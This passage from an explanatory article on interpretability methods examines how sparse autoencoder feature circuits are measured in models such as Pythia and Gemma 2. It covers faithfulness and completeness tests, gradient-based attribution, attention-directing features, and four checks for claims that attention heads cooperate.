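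*Sparse Feature Circuits* applies these scores to subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". This is a grammatical task, not factual recall. The paper uses SAEs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and tests the circuits on held-out sentences.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and error nodes that explain most of the behaviour | about 100 | about 500 |
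| Neurons needed to explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes in the circuit studied in detail | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The researchers point out that the comparison with neurons is not quite fair, because a single error node contains a whole vector, which in Gemma 2 2B is 2,304 numbers. They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful even a large circuit could be. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm. This is encouraging for attention-output SAEs, although errors in a single layer's output do less damage anyway.

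The last two rows of the table concern how many features a person can read. To keep that number manageable, the researchers chose circuits that accounted for only about a fifth of the behaviour. Their explanation of these circuits is convincing, but either the same mechanism or a different one could produce the other four fifths.

In the completeness test, removing only a few feature nodes eliminated the models' performance, even with all the error nodes left in place. The errors therefore could not do the task without those features. But removing any one necessary part of a mechanism can make it fail, so this result doesn't show that the removed features were the whole mechanism. A circuit can score well on completeness while omitting an equally necessary component, as can happen with heads in an AND relation.

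The faithfulness test also skipped the first third of each circuit, because early components tend to process specific words and the test sentences used different words. This is reasonable for studying grammar but not for studying facts. In Pythia-2.8B, the MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport are in the first third of the model, so the same rule would leave the lookup untested.

Averages can also hide errors. Suppose the full model gives the right word a lead of 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit gives it a lead of 6 on one and 0 on the other. Both leads average 3, so faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Researchers should publish the score for each fact, or at least the spread of scores, because facts about different athletes may depend on different heads.

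### Why a circuit for one prompt may not generalise

Gradient estimates are least reliable for large changes, and two prompts can produce very different activations. If a neuron outputs $\max(0, u - 3)$ and $u$ falls from 4 on the original prompt to 0 on the comparison prompt, the output drops by 1, but the gradient at 4 predicts a drop of 4.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* mostly uses a more accurate method called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points between the two inputs. Here, two of the ten points are above 3, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimated drop is 0.8. The researchers found that the simple estimate was generally accurate for SAE features and errors but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and early residual stream. Integrated gradients corrected much of this underestimation. But both estimates depend on the two prompts, and the same neuron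 might have no effect with another pair.

Freezing the attention weights also makes a graph specific to its prompt. Removing a feature that only makes heads attend to "Jordan" would weaken everything they write from that position, but a graph with frozen attention would predict no change.

QK attribution recovers the missing effect for one prompt. To get closer to a general mechanism, researchers can average effects over many prompts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* does this by matching word positions across sentences with the same structure. Averaging removes the quirks of individual sentences, but the result may still apply only to that structure. The model could use different heads for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "The sport that made Michael Jordan famous is".

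### Features that direct attention

Deriving a feature's role from the model's weights also avoids depending on single prompts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* separates features that promote recognisable words from features that direct the next layer's attention. It treats a feature as semantic if its effect is concentrated on a few words and the words linked to it have similar spellings and embeddings. By this standard, about a quarter of the residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B are semantic. The share depends on thresholds that the researchers calibrated by hand, although an independent language model's judgements mostly matched the resulting labels.

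For attention, the paper calculates how strongly each feature, as a query, would match every other feature as a key in each head. A softmax turns the scores into simulated attention weights. Two kinds of feature stand out:

- A query specialist gives more than 95 per cent of its simulated attention to just ten key features in at least one head.
- A key hub receives more than 25 per cent of the attention, on average, from the ten query features that attend to it most.

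The researchers then removed query specialists and key hubs on real text and compared the effect with removing other features of the same size at the same position. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention more in 93 to 100 per cent of comparisons, and the median ratio between the two effects was at least 43. For key hubs, the figures were 88 to 98 per cent and at least 9. The weights therefore predict which features direct attention.

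In most layers of Gemma, features without a clear link to particular words contribute more to attention than features with one. The opposite is true in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher who keeps only features with sensible labels might therefore keep "basketball" in a Gemma circuit and discard the feature that makes several heads attend to "Jordan".

The simulation lets every feature in the dictionary compete for attention, whereas a real text contains only some of them. It also leaves the distance between words out of its score and covers only the next layer. The ablations used the text on which each feature was most active, and they measured changes in attention but not in the model's answer. To link a key hub to factual recall, a researcher would have to remove it from the keys at "Jordan" and measure both the heads' attention and the lead of "basketball".

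### Checks for a claim that heads cooperate

Suppose SAE features suggest that L18H5 and L20H3 in Gemma 2 2B add separate evidence about an athlete's sport. The following four checks would make the claim credible.

1. **Test a prediction without the SAE.** If the features suggest that L18H5 writes an athlete's team and L20H3 writes the sport, direct logit attribution on the heads' full outputs should show the same difference. This includes anything in the error term. Researchers should write down the prediction before running the test, since it is easy to find some agreement afterwards. Kissane and colleagues' tests of the two induction heads in GPT-2 Small are a good model.

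2. **Remove the heads separately and together.** If the heads add separate evidence, the joint fall in the lead over a close rival should be about the sum of the two separate falls. Researchers should repeat the test with later components frozen, to measure self-repair, and insert each head's output into a prompt about another sport, in case overdetermination hides both effects.

3. **Use a second dictionary.** It should have a different size or random starting point, and ideally a different design. The labels need not match, but the same heads should contribute similar amounts along the same output direction. Agreement rules out an accident of one training run. It doesn't rule out a bias that both dictionaries share, such as merging heads that are usually active together. An SAE with a frozen random decoder is a useful control, because a result that also appears there can't be evidence for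 the learned directions.

4. **Hold back some facts.** The test should use athletes and wordings that played no part in choosing the features or heads. Chaudhary and Geiger divided their data by pairs of cities, so the same city could appear in both training and test. That was deliberate, to give the SAEs the best chance, but it means that a mask could succeed by learning about individual cities. Dividing by athlete prevents this. The number of athletes also matters. If the prediction holds for 30 out of 30 randomly chosen athletes, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.
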